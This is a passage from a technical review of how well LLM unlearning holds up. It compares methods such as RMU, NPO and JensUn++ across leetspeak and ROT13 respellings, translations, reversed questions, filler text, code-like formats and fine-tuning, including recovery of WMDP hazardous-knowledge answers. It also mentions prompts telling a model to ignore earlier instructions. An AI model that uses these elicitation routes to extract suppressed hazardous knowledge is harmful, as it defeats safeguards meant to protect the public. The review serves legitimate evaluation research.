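- PDU also pushes down the forgotten answers, but treats the balance between forgetting and retaining as a constrained optimization problem.
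- JensUn, which Singh and colleagues introduced, trains the model to reply "No idea".
- JensUn++, the new method in the SUITE study, trains the model to refuse in a full sentence.

JensUn++ also trains the model to break off an answer it has already started. In half of the training examples, the refusal comes directly after the question, and in the other half it comes after the first part of the correct answer. When the researchers unlearned the Challenger disaster without the half-finished answers, the model still revealed 12 of the 25 facts under at least one wording, compared with none when they included them. The training loss in that run had fallen below one millionth, so the suppression failed on other wordings even though the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly.

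### Ten variants that the models had not seen

The researchers then wrote ten more variants of each direct question and kept them out of both training and tuning. Two variants change the spelling, one with leetspeak and the other with random capitals. A third scrambles the word order. The other seven translate the question into French or Spanish, add an irrelevant opening, a false premise or a command-like prefix such as "Identify:", give the model a role to play, or turn the question into a riddle.

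The leetspeak is light. In the example that Peleg and colleagues give, a question about the shuttle's pilot becomes:

`Wh0 w4s th3 p1lot of th3 Ch4llenger on 1ts f1nal f1ght 1n 1986?`

The respelling replaces the "a" in "Challenger" but neither "e", changes only one vowel in "pilot", and drops a letter from "flight". It follows no fixed rule, so it isn't strictly an encoding. But it does break up the name, which is what matters most if the name's usual tokens trigger the suppression.

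This is how many of the 100 facts Llama-3.2-3B revealed after unlearning the topics one after another:

| Model | Direct questions | Ten variants | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 | 64 | 91 |
| GradDiff | 6 | 10 | 29 |
| NPO | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| PDU | 0 | 5 | 18 |
| JensUn | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The study pools the ten variants. Let $c_{iv}$ be 1 if variant $v$ brings out fact $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The score in the middle column, as a share of the facts, is

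$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \max_v c_{iv} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} c_{i,\text{leetspeak}}.$$

Leetspeak alone can therefore have recovered at most 10 facts from the GradDiff model, 3 from the NPO model and none from the JensUn++ model. The results for the other two models were similar. The variants recovered 49 facts from the original Ministral model and 1 to 5 from its unlearned versions. They recovered 54 from the original Qwen model and 0 to 19 from its unlearned versions.

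These ceilings offer limited reassurance, because the original model's score on leetspeak alone is also unknown. Suppose leetspeak drew only 12 facts from the original Llama model and 6 from the GradDiff version. Both numbers are consistent with the table, and adjusted recovery would be 50% if a reference model scored zero. A score as low as 12 is plausible for a small model, since Llama 3.1 8B could hardly read the leetspeak that Handa and colleagues gave it, though that may have been heavier than SUITE's.

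There is also weak evidence that the variants got past the suppression. All three original models revealed fewer facts on the variants than on the ordinary direct questions, as expected if the variants are harder. But of the 30 unlearned models (five methods, three models and two orders of unlearning), 16 revealed more facts on the variants, 9 revealed the same number, and only 5 revealed fewer. The largest gain was in the Llama model where JensUn was applied to all four topics together, which revealed no facts on direct questions and 7 on the variants. The gains are small, the 30 models share the same questions, and any of the ten variants could be responsible, including the translations.

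Peleg and colleagues conclude that what the models learned from SUITE carries over to unseen kinds of question. The results support this for the ten variants together, but extending it to ciphers would be a stretch. The models were small, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. Replies were limited to 50 tokens, which left little room to write out the decoded question before answering it. Some of the low scores may also come from broken output. In the Llama results above, a judge model classed 77% to 84% of the replies to forget-set questions as gibberish after GradDiff, JensUn and PDU, compared with 25% after NPO and none after JensUn++.

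### Reversed questions recovered more

For most of the unlearning methods, reversing a question recovered far more facts than respelling it. In the Llama results, reversed questions recovered 29 facts after GradDiff and 20 after NPO, while the ten respelled variants together recovered 10 and 3. Testing these models only with leetspeak would have missed most of the facts they could still produce.

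The reversed results are uneven across topics, however. All 20 of NPO's recovered facts came from the Salem witch trials, as did 15 of PDU's 18 and 18 of GradDiff's 29. A reversed question about Salem gives details of the trials and asks which event they describe. A model could answer many of these questions if it knew only that Massachusetts held famous witch trials, even if it had lost all 25 details. The study has no reference model to show how often this would work. Some of the recovered answers may therefore be educated guesses, though the model still had to produce the topic's name.

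### Broader training data helped

Reversed questions did much better still when the training data were narrow. Peleg and colleagues showed this with a smaller training set, modeled on an earlier benchmark by Singh and colleagues. Its forget set had only direct questions about the Challenger disaster, and its retain set had only questions on related topics, such as other accidents and space missions. The full SUITE training set adds reversed questions to the forget set. It also adds harmless questions about the shuttle itself, questions with the same form as the forbidden ones, questions with the same words, and general knowledge to the retain set.

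The table shows the share of the 25 Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B still revealed after each kind of training:

| Method | Direct: narrow → full | Direct or indirect: narrow → full | Reversed: narrow → full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% → 4% | 12% → 4% | 8% → 0% |
| NPO | 16% → 8% | 28% → 12% | 92% → 0% |
| PDU | 12% → 12% | 24% → 20% | 92% → 24% |
| RMU | 4% → 8% | 80% → 68% | 100% → 96% |
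| JensUn | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 12% → 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 4% → 0% |

After narrow training, NPO and PDU suppressed answers to nearly all the direct questions but almost none of the reversed ones. Adding reversed questions to the training set closed most of that gap. Adding some encoded questions to the forget set might similarly help with encodings, though nobody in this study tried it.

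The results on the indirect questions are more encouraging, since broader training improved forgetting on them even though neither training set contained any. With those questions included, NPO's score fell from 28% to 12%, and GradDiff's from 12% to 4%. Broader training also did less damage. GradDiff's average score on the retain questions was 23.8% after narrow training and 45.2% after full training, against 51.1% for the original model.

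The improvement can't be attributed to the reversed questions alone, because the two runs differed in other ways. The researchers tuned each method separately for each training set and trained for more passes on the full one. They also paired each forget question with a retain question in the same style, so the model had to distinguish them by content. Without the pairing, PDU's score on reversed questions rose from 24% to 60%, and NPO's from 0% to 12%.

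The ten variants were tested only on models with the full training. Most developers unlearn with something closer to the narrow set, and nobody knows how well leetspeak would work against models trained that way.

### "Challenger" and "challenger"

RMU hardly improved with better data. Even at ten times the usual learning rate, it left 76% of the reversed questions answerable, and by then the model's MMLU score had dropped from 57.7% to 23.5%, no better than guessing. The researchers tested only the five best methods on the ten variants. Unfortunately, this excluded RMU, which had shown the clearest sensitivity to spelling.

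Peleg and colleagues asked the models with narrow training ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", once with a capital C and once without. The RMU model answered all ten with gibberish when the word was capitalized, and gave readable though often wrong answers when it wasn't. For example, when asked which American company makes a muscle car called the Challenger, it produced a string of broken phrases, but with "challenger" in lower case it answered "Dodge". The researchers conclude that RMU had learned a filter for one token.

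Among the other methods, JensUn produced its trained "No" in six of the ten replies when the name was capitalized and two of the ten when it was not. GradDiff's replies were badly degraded with both spellings, while those of PDU and JensUn++ were fluent with both. The effect of respelling a name therefore depends on the method, and the test of the ten variants did not include the method most affected.

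Because the questions were harmless, they show RMU forgetting too much, not forbidden knowledge coming back. But the scores after narrow training support the same conclusion. RMU revealed only one of the 25 facts on direct questions, all of which name the Challenger. When the researchers also counted indirect questions, which leave the name out, it revealed 20. On reversed questions, where the name appears only in the answer, it revealed all 25. The simplest explanation is that the name itself set off most of the suppression. If so, a question about the "Ch4llenger" or the `Punyyratre` (the same name in ROT13) would probably avoid the suppression, provided the model could read the name. This remains an inference, because indirect and reversed questions also differ from direct ones in other ways.

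*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for the opposite prediction. It argues that unlearning works by shifting the model's focus away from the key tokens of the forgotten knowledge. Its recovery method emphasises those tokens in the prompt to restore that focus, without changing the model, and it recovered about twice as much as repeatedly sampling answers did. If the model needs to attend to "Challenger" to recall the fact, a respelling that breaks the name into fragments could make recall harder. The two accounts may each be right about different unlearning methods. RMU disrupts the activations for forget-set text, so it could easily make a word harmful to the model's answers. A method that only lowers the probability of certain answers might leave the word useful but reduce the model's attention to it.

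### Rewritten questions about hazardous knowledge

The other relevant experiments used WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and kept normal spelling. In the first of these, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model's output steady on harmless text. They rewrote the questions as poems and conversations, simplified the vocabulary, put filler text in front, and translated them into 11 languages. They also tried prompts that began with five solved questions on another subject.

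One of their rewrites looks a little like a code because it replaces technical terms with letters such as X and Y. But the prompt first defines each letter, with something like "X is the Challenger. Which company makes X?" The sensitive words still appear in their normal spelling, so the rewrite can't test whether hiding them would help.

The paper reports that simple prompts raised accuracy more than tenfold in some cases. The table gives the results on WMDP, taking the most effective prompt for each model. The last two columns count only the questions to which the model gave an answer:

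| Subject and model | Original | Plain question | Best prompt | Plain, answered only | Best prompt, answered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% | 68.9% | 33.3% |
| Biology, Zephyr, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 32.1% |
| Biology, Llama, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 59.4% | 48.6% |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 29.6% | 30.4% |
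| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr, RMU | 42.0% | 10.6% | 24.1% | 39.8% | 37.3% |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, LLMU | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, RMU | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 33.6% | 27.4% |

Translating the cybersecurity questions into Farsi produced the largest increase in accuracy, from 1.0% to 17.8%. That is still below the 25% expected from blind guessing, as are the other three best scores in cybersecurity. The unlearned models scored so low because they usually failed to pick an option. The Llama model with LLMU answered about 2% of the plain questions and about 38% of the Farsi ones, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly. Across the table, the prompts got the models to answer more often but hardly ever more accurately.

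The unlearned Llama model may still have had the knowledge. In Farsi, it was right on 46.8% of the questions it answered, about the same as the original model's score on all the questions. It may have answered mainly the easier questions, but a model with no knowledge would get about a quarter right whichever ones it answered.

Doshi and Stickland also trained the unlearned models further on ordinary web text. Afterwards the Llama model with RMU scored 72.0% on the biology questions, slightly above the original 71.0%. The best of their prompts had brought it only to 21.3%. A short run on ordinary web text is unlikely to have taught the model that much dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, even though prompts using poems and translations had failed to recover it.

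### Outputs, logits and probes

A model that won't produce an answer might still hold the knowledge internally. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using most of the same rewrites. They scored the letter the model wrote, compared its logits (the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token) for the letters A to D, and trained probes on each layer's activations to predict the correct option.

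The Zephyr model with RMU did poorly on every measure. On the plain questions, it wrote a valid letter only 37% of the time, and the right answer had the highest of the four logits on 30% of questions. Logit accuracy stayed between 27% and 33% when the questions were rewritten. When the model failed to write a valid letter, its logits were right 25% of the time, the same as guessing. Probing the model revealed nothing useful either.

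One rewrite replaced the technical terms in each question with everyday words. Accuracy should have risen if RMU's suppression depended on those terms alone, but it stayed at 30%. This seems to conflict with the result for "Challenger". The answer options may explain the difference, since the instructions for this rewrite covered only the question and would have left any technical terms in the options. The forget sets also differ. WMDP's consists of long articles about a whole field, so many more words can trigger RMU's suppression than with a few questions about one shuttle.

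Another method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), failed when a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi preceded the question, which stayed in plain English. The Hindi raised accuracy on Zephyr from about 30% to 57.3%, not far below the original model's 66.5%, while English and Latin filler raised it only to about 40%. The Hindi also raised accuracy for ELM versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, but not for models unlearned with other methods. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way a tokenizer splits Hindi might disrupt the suppression, but they leave this for future work.

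This result is more relevant to encodings than any of the rewrites are, because a question in base64 also fills the prompt with unusual tokens. If such a question recovered an answer from an ELM model, the cause might be that the suppression missed the decoded question, or it might be the unusual tokens themselves. A tester could distinguish the two by putting meaningless base64 in front of the same question in plain English.

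The Hindi filler also made it much easier to read the right answer from the ELM model's activations with probes. So when a probe finds nothing, this shows only that the answer is missing from the activations for that prompt. Doshi and Stickland took the RMU version of Zephyr that the WMDP team released and brought its biology score back to 65.7% by training it on ordinary web text, so the knowledge had survived. Jang and colleagues used the same model and describe RMU as removing knowledge robustly. Their three measures support this description because none of them detected the surviving knowledge.

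Jang and colleagues also conclude that testers learn little more from logits than from the output. That may be true only of multiple choice, where only the logits for the four answer letters matter. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* found a great deal of information about private details, such as postcodes, in the logits, even in a model that had learned to reply "I don't know". An encoded answer is more like a postcode than a multiple-choice letter, since the model has to produce a string of characters, so anyone testing for encoded answers has good reason to check the logits as well as the text.

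### Disguises that keep the spelling

The word "obfuscation" can be misleading in this literature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, tested unlearned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on four rewritten sets of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, none of which changes the spelling or encodes a term. The set they call obfuscation only turns each question into a hypothetical ("if someone wanted to..."). The other three ask the model to play a professor, tell it to ignore earlier instructions, or wrap the question in a story.

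Their experiment is still useful because it includes a model that certainly had the knowledge. One method they tested uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. The method finds a feature for cyber threats and turns it down while the model runs. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only suppress the knowledge. It cut accuracy on the plain questions from 37.6% to 29.9%, but on the four rewritten sets accuracy returned to between 33% and 42%.

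The upper end of that range is higher than the original model's score on plain questions, so the gain can't all be suppressed knowledge coming back. The rewrites may have made the questions easier for any model, and the comparison of the rewrites covers only unlearned models. The steering had also severely damaged the model, cutting its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 43.8% to zero.

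Wang and colleagues' own method changes the weights to push the activations for forget-set text towards features unrelated to cybersecurity, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. Both methods held up against changes of framing. Accuracy with Wang and colleagues' method stayed at or below 25% on all four rewritten sets, and RMU's average was less than three percentage points higher.

A fixed list of rewrites gives only a lower limit on what a model can still reveal. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had another AI model write and improve thousands of prompts. These prompts recovered answers to 60% of the TOFU questions from a model that had leaked 2% when asked normally. However, the prompt-writing model had access to the correct answers and may have passed on clues.

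## Questions framed as code, tables and other formats

An encoding hides the words of a question. A format leaves the words readable and changes what surrounds them. Here are four ways to ask for Stephen King's year of birth:

- Prose question: `When was Stephen King born?`
- Python dictionary to complete: `birth_year = {"Jane Austen": 1775, "Stephen King":`
- JSON record: `{"name": "Stephen King", "occupation": "writer", "birth_year": null}`
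- Table row, under the headings name, occupation and birth year: `| Stephen King | writer | ? |`

All four versions contain the name in its normal spelling. If unlearning tied the suppression to the name, or to the internal representation the name activates, the suppression should work on all of them. If it tied the suppression to a question template, the suppression might fail on the last three, because they contain no question and don't fit a stock answer such as "Stephen King was born in 1947". Changing the format therefore mainly tests whether suppression depends on templates, while a cipher removes both the name and the template.

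A question in a new format needs no decoding, so researchers can use it to test even the small models common in unlearning research, and a wrong answer is easier to interpret. Most experiments so far have used quiz formats, such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank.

### Form-dependent bias

In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) use the term "form-dependent bias" for unlearning that works on the form of text used in training but fails on other expressions of the same knowledge. They distinguish two kinds. In cross-task transfer failure, a method becomes less effective as the task differs more from the training format, for example when questions are replaced by fill-in-the-blank sentences. In unseen token generalization failure, the model can still express the fact through tokens that unlearning never suppressed. For example, a model that has learned not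 to write "1947" may still choose option A when A stands for 1947.

To measure both, they built a benchmark called ORT from the 200 famous people in RWKU. It asks about each person in four formats: ordinary questions, questions that the model must answer letter by letter, fill-in-the-blank sentences, and multiple choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, rewrote the ordinary questions as letter-by-letter questions and the fill-in-the-blank sentences as multiple choice, so each pair asks for the same facts.

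Ye and colleagues used four methods to unlearn the first 100 people, one at a time, from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Gradient ascent and NPO trained the model on running text about the person. Refusal training used questions paired with refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer. The table shows the average probability that Llama gave to the correct answer about a forgotten person. The last row gives results for the remedy that Ye and colleagues propose.

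| Model | Question | Same question, letter by letter | Fill in the blank | Same fact, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 36.3% | 39.5% | 57.2% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 35.1% | 36.1% | 57.5% |
| Refusal training | 19.3% | 34.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 23.5% | 37.5% | 56.3% | 68.3% |
| Concept redirection | 13.1% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 54.0% |

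Refusal training most clearly failed to transfer across formats. It cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on questions, which resemble its training examples, but by only 34% on fill-in-the-blank prompts and 6% on multiple choice. DPO followed the same pattern. Gradient ascent and NPO worked about as well on fill-in-the-blank prompts as on questions, presumably because they were trained on running text. Both did much worse when the answer was a letter label or a spelled-out word.

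### The control for format

As with encodings, a tester needs the original model's score in every format. Before unlearning, Llama gave the right answer a 46% probability on questions and 77% on fill-in-the-blank items. The fill-in-the-blank items cover partly different facts, but models differ just as much when the facts are the same. Spelling out the answers lowered the original Llama's score from 46% to 42% and the original Mistral's from 64% to 27%.

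Comparing raw scores across formats would therefore mislead. After refusal training, Llama answered 51% of the blanks and 19% of the questions correctly, so the blanks seem to recover more than two and a half times as much. The gap is much smaller relative to the original model's scores, of which Llama kept 66% on blanks and 42% on questions.

Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing. If each question has four options, complete ignorance would lower Llama's score from 71.5% to about 25%, a cut of 65%. Gradient ascent's cut of 20% is nearly a third of that, which is closer to its 49% cut on fill-in-the-blank questions than the uncorrected 20% is. Refusal training's cut of 6% is still very small. If 25% replaces the reference model's score in the formula for adjusted recovery, multiple choice recovered about 69% of the original model's knowledge after gradient ascent and 91%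 after refusal training. But scores based on answer letters can exaggerate how much a model regains. When Feng and colleagues trained unlearned models further, accuracy returned to the original level if they scored the letters but not if they scored the text of the answers.

Refusal training lowered Llama's score on ordinary questions about people in the retain set, whom it was supposed to remember, by 48%, nearly as much as the 58% for the forgotten people. Ye and colleagues saw the model refuse questions unrelated to the person it had unlearned. As in the earlier RWKU experiment, it had largely learned to refuse questions. Gradient ascent also harmed retained facts more on fill-in-the-blank questions (21%) than on multiple choice (8%), so part of its apparent success on fill-in-the-blank questions came from damaging the model's ability to answer that format rather than from removing the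 forgotten facts.

### Answers spelled letter by letter

The letter-by-letter questions are the closest to a test of encoded answers. The model writes the same answer in the same alphabet but uses different tokens, so suppression that only makes the usual tokens unlikely should fail to block the answer.

On Llama, unlearning suppressed spelled-out answers much less than ordinary ones. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of an ordinary answer by 42% and of a spelled-out answer by 15%. For NPO, the reductions were 47% and 17%. The original Llama was almost as good at spelling out its answers as at writing them normally, so the smaller reductions are not due to spelling being a harder task. This supports the prediction that an answer in cipher could escape suppression tied to the answer's tokens, at least in a model that can write the cipher. However, spelling a word is much easier than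 converting it to a cipher, so the test is only a partial substitute for one with ciphers. ORT also has no reference model to show how many of the answers a model could guess.

Mistral seems to be an exception to this because NPO damaged its ability to spell out answers about anyone. NPO cut spelled-out answers about the forgotten people by 80% and ordinary ones by 53%, but it also cut spelled-out answers about people in the retain set by 72%. By contrast, refusal training made Mistral's spelled-out answers about the forgotten people 3% more likely.

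ORT covers only natural-language questions. Its threat model excludes optimizers and any tampering with the prompt, which rules out respelled or enciphered questions.

### Redirecting the name

Ye and colleagues argue that no method's training data can cover every format, so a method should act on what all formats share, the model's internal representation of the person. Their method, rank-one concept redirection, edits the model so that "Stephen King" produces the internal representation of somebody else, who was Donald Trump in the main experiments.

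It relies on earlier findings about how models recall facts. As a model reads a sentence, information about a person gathers at the last token of the name, and the layers then add the person's attributes at that position. The method runs five sentences containing the name through the model and averages the activations there. Call this average $k$. At the chosen layer, a weight matrix $W$ turns $k$ into an output $v$. The method computes a new output

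$$v' = v + (h_{\text{Trump}} - h_{\text{King}}),$$

where each $h$ is the model's usual activation for that name after the layer. It then adds to $W$ the matrix

$$\Delta = \frac{(v' - v)\,k^{\top}P}{1 + k^{\top}Pk}.$$

This is a simpler way to write the paper's formula. $P$ is a projection that removes every direction used by ordinary text. The researchers estimated these directions from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. $\Delta$ therefore adds almost nothing for ordinary text. For the name, it adds $v' - v$ multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^{\top}Pk$. When $s$ is large, the output moves nearly all the way to $v'$.

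The edit needs no training and took 21 seconds per person, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO. On Llama, it beat the other methods in all four formats and lowered scores on retained facts by no more than 8%. The edited model gave *The Art of the Deal* as the title of King's first published novel. Its output also had King's family settling in Queens when he was 11.

The results on Mistral were more mixed. NPO suppressed more on fill-in-the-blank sentences, with a 55% cut against 45%. Three of the other methods also cut the spelled-out answers further, but all three badly damaged the spelling of retained answers.

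The choice of substitute mattered somewhat. Famous people worked better than obscure ones, and people generally worked better than an avocado or the game *Minecraft*. Redirecting the name to random noise was slightly less effective. Redirecting it to a refusal worked best on ordinary questions, but the results varied more between formats.

Even the standard version's effect depended heavily on the question format. It cut Llama's score by 71% on questions, 60% on blanks, 29% on spelled-out answers and 25% on multiple choice. With the same 25% allowance for guessing, adjusted recovery on multiple choice would still be about 62%. The edit is a form of suppression because it leaves most of the model unchanged, and what the model knows about King may survive in later layers under a different internal representation.

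The edit's success should depend on the model recognising the name early. The researchers edited layers 4 to 6 of Llama's 32 and found that deeper edits worked less well. A JSON record that contains "Stephen King" would probably activate the edit, since the name is intact. A question in ROT13 might not, because the model would have to decode the name by layer 6. Asking who wrote *Carrie* could also avoid the edit, since the question never mentions King. Both of these failures are inferences. The *Carrie* question is the more pressing concern because SUITE's reversed questions, which also leave out the name, recovered more unlearned information than its respelled ones did.

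### Invented authors in five other formats

TOFU allows a cleaner comparison because its facts are invented. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) rewrote TOFU's questions in other formats a year before ORT. They taught the facts to Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 as questions and answers, then made the models unlearn some of them in the same format. For the unlearning, they used gradient ascent, GradDiff, and a version of gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

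The three new formats were multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank sentences and analogy. An analogy question gives one author's name and birthplace, then a second author's name, and the model has to supply the missing birthplace. This resembles a table with one complete row and one gap.

On ordinary questions, the unlearned Llama scored far below the model that had learned the facts, but still above the untaught model, which had never seen them. On fill-in-the-blank sentences, the unlearned Llama kept much more of its advantage over the untaught model. For all three methods and both models, forgetting broadly looked good on questions and worse elsewhere. However, the untaught model is probably too low a baseline, because it had no training on the retained authors either.

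No single format always revealed the most. In some of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the model chose the right option but could not write the answer. In another, it nearly answered the ordinary question correctly but failed in the other formats. Testing only one extra format would therefore have missed some of the surviving facts.

The remaining two formats test for side effects. Comprehension puts the facts in a passage and asks about them, so a model can answer without recalling them. The unlearned models did worse at this than before unlearning, which means unlearning had harmed their ability to use information in the prompt. A question framed as a complete table would have the same problem, since a model might fail to read out a value that the table contains.

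In the odd-one-out format, the model must pick the one option that comes from a different set than the rest, where the two sets are the forgotten facts and the retained facts. A model that knows both sets has no basis for telling them apart. Successful unlearning should improve its accuracy, because only the retained facts will be familiar.

### From questions to running text

Filling in a missing value in a Python dictionary or a half-filled table is a form of text completion, so results on ordinary text completion are relevant to both. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) compared text completion with question answering after unlearning Harry Potter from Llama-3.2-3B.

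The study's own method starts with a copy of the model prompted to answer as if it had never known the books. The model is then trained to produce similar scores for the most likely next tokens without that prompt. It trains on 100 questions about Harry Potter, without answers, and a similar number of unrelated questions. The table gives word overlap with the correct text, out of 100, and shows a range where the study tried several versions of a method on the questions.

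| Method | Harry Potter questions | Harry Potter completions | Unrelated completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 26.5 | 65.8 |
| NPO | 21.6–30.2 | 4.8 | 50.2 |
| SimNPO | 17.6 | 31.3 | 64.7 |
| Refusal training | 31.0–31.9 | 35.7 | 70.4 |
| DUET, trained on questions | 4.3 | 7.1 | 55.3 |
| DUET, trained on statements to continue | – | 1.6 | 67.2 |

SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model, nearly halved the overlap on questions but raised it above the original model's level on completions. NPO reduced the overlap strongly on completions but only a little on questions. Which method ranks higher therefore depends on whether the tester uses questions or completions.

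DUET did better than most methods. After training on questions, the model kept 13% of its original overlap on questions and 27% on completions. When Zhong and colleagues rewrote the training questions as unfinished statements, overlap on completions fell to 6% of the original, and the model kept more of its ability to complete unrelated text. Small differences on the completion test mean little, because continuations can share words by chance. The test also had only 100 items for each topic and no reference model.

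*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) found a smaller effect of format. Its facts come from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a triple such as (Einstein, won, Nobel Prize). DeepSeek-V3, another AI model, turned each triple into prose questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the models being tested are never given a triple.

Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B's answers overlapped with the correct ones by 0.93 out of 1 on questions and 0.96 on fill-in-the-blank prompts. NPO reduced the overlap to 0.37 and 0.43, so it worked nearly as well on blanks. A version of DPO did equally well on questions but reduced the overlap on blanks only to 0.61, consistent with the weakness Ye and colleagues found. According to the paper, training used only direct questions. However, a heading in its results could mean that there was separate training on blanks, which would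 make this a weaker test of transfer.

Again, reversing the question mattered more than changing its format. After NPO, overlap on reversed questions was still 0.79, down from 0.90. Dahal and colleagues propose adding related facts to the training as anchors that must stay the same. This lowered the overlap to zero on direct questions and 0.28 on reversed ones, while the score on retained facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.70.

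### New wording in the same formats

Changing a question's format nearly always changes its wording too, so if unlearning fails to transfer to a new format, the format may not be the cause. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) provide a check on this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They extracted claims from scientific papers and wrote up to eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats. They divided the questions into two sets, unlearned one, and tested the model on the other.

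For claims from computer science, GradDiff lowered the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from 94% to 58% on the questions it trained on. On the other questions about the same claims, accuracy went only from 89% to 88%. New wording alone was enough to bring back nearly everything, even though both sets contained the same four formats. The error rates by format were:

| Format | Wrong on the unlearned questions | Wrong on other questions about the same claims |
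|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15% | 7% |
| True or false | 67% | 0% |
| Fill in the blank | 39% | 17% |
| Assertion and reason | 51% | 18% |

An assertion–reason question asks whether two statements are true and whether one explains the other. Paul and colleagues conclude that simple formats such as true or false are easier to unlearn than multiple choice, which requires deeper understanding. But the figures could also mean that the model learned to give the opposite answer to true-or-false questions. It got 67% of them wrong, whereas a model that had lost the claims would get about half wrong by guessing. With only two possible answers, making the right one less likely makes the wrong one more likely. On multiple choice, guessing would get about three quarters wrong, but the model got only 15% wrong, which suggests it retained most of the answers even on questions it was trained to forget.

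The zero in the table may have a similar explanation. In the paper's examples, each claim has one true and one false version. If the division often put the two versions in different sets, a model that had learned to reply "False" would get the false version right without remembering the claim. Unlike those in other studies, the fill-in-the-blank questions in the paper's examples offer two phrases to choose from.

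Unlearning did sometimes transfer. When the researchers used NPO with a retain set to unlearn medical claims from Llama-3-8B, accuracy fell from 72% to 27% on the unlearned questions and from 56% to 15% on the others. The model's MMLU score also dropped from 65% to 47%, although it did better than before on the retained questions. In a small test of 50 open questions, answers that GradDiff had targeted through the quiz formats also became less likely in free text. That test had no retained questions, so general damage to the model could explain the drop.

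### Training on more than one form

If unlearning depends on the form of its examples, presenting each example in several forms might help. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) tried this with forms that differ much more than paraphrases do. They gave a model each TOFU question as text, synthetic speech and an image of the printed words, always with the same answer, and updated the model on all three together.

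Their theory explains why this could work. Suppose a change to the weights can alter an answer's probability through a content direction, which every form of the question shares, or through a surface direction that belongs to one form. Assume that these directions are all at right angles and equally strong. With $M$ forms in training, the smallest change that has the desired effect on every form carries over to a new form by a share of

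$$\nu = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1 + M},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the text's surface direction that the new form also has. For a form with nothing in common but its content, $\rho = 0$, so training on one form gives $\nu = 1/2$ and training on three gives $\nu = 3/4$. This is a simplified case of their result, which concerns making answers more likely, but the same algebra applies to making them less likely.

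Kulshreshtha and colleagues used SimNPO to make a model forget ten TOFU authors. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model behaves like a reference model on the forgotten questions, rose from 13.8 to 54.5 out of 100, and performance on other knowledge improved slightly. The result varied between runs, with a margin of 20 points either way. Paraphrases alone brought no improvement, and combining paraphrases with speech and images brought little or none, which the theory would not predict. They tested the unlearned model only on text questions, so they did not measure whether it had also forgotten the material in other formats.

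### Code, JSON, SQL and tables

None of these format experiments put a question in code, JSON, SQL or a table. They used quizzes and running text, so any conclusion about program code or structured data is an inference. The most direct inference is that models that have learned to refuse may fail to do so when given a half-written dictionary, because their refusals depend heavily on the prompt looking like a question. SimNPO's failure on completions suggests that other methods could have the same weakness.

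Code, unlike a quiz, can also change how a name is spelled. Programmers usually write a name used as a variable in lower case with underscores, as in `stephen_king.birth_year`. This changes the name's tokens, and RMU reacted to "Challenger" but much less to "challenger". If a model revealed King's year of birth in reply to such a line, the cause could be the code or the spelling. Keeping the name as a quoted string, with its capitals and space, removes most of this difference, but many tokenizers still treat a word after a quotation mark differently from the same word after a space.

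The answer can change form too. King was born on 21 September 1947, which might be written in Python as `date(1947, 9, 21)`. The year is the same, but the month is now a number, so suppression tied to the word "September" would not apply.

Structured prompts often contain more hints than a plain question. A field called `birth_year` indicates that the answer is a year, and a completed entry for Jane Austen shows the expected format. Testers therefore need to give the reference and original models exactly the same record, especially because a small model may answer questions well but handle JSON badly, just as Mistral could answer questions but struggled to spell out the answers. If the model returns the right year in a record with a missing bracket, a program that accepts only valid JSON would count the answer as forgotten.

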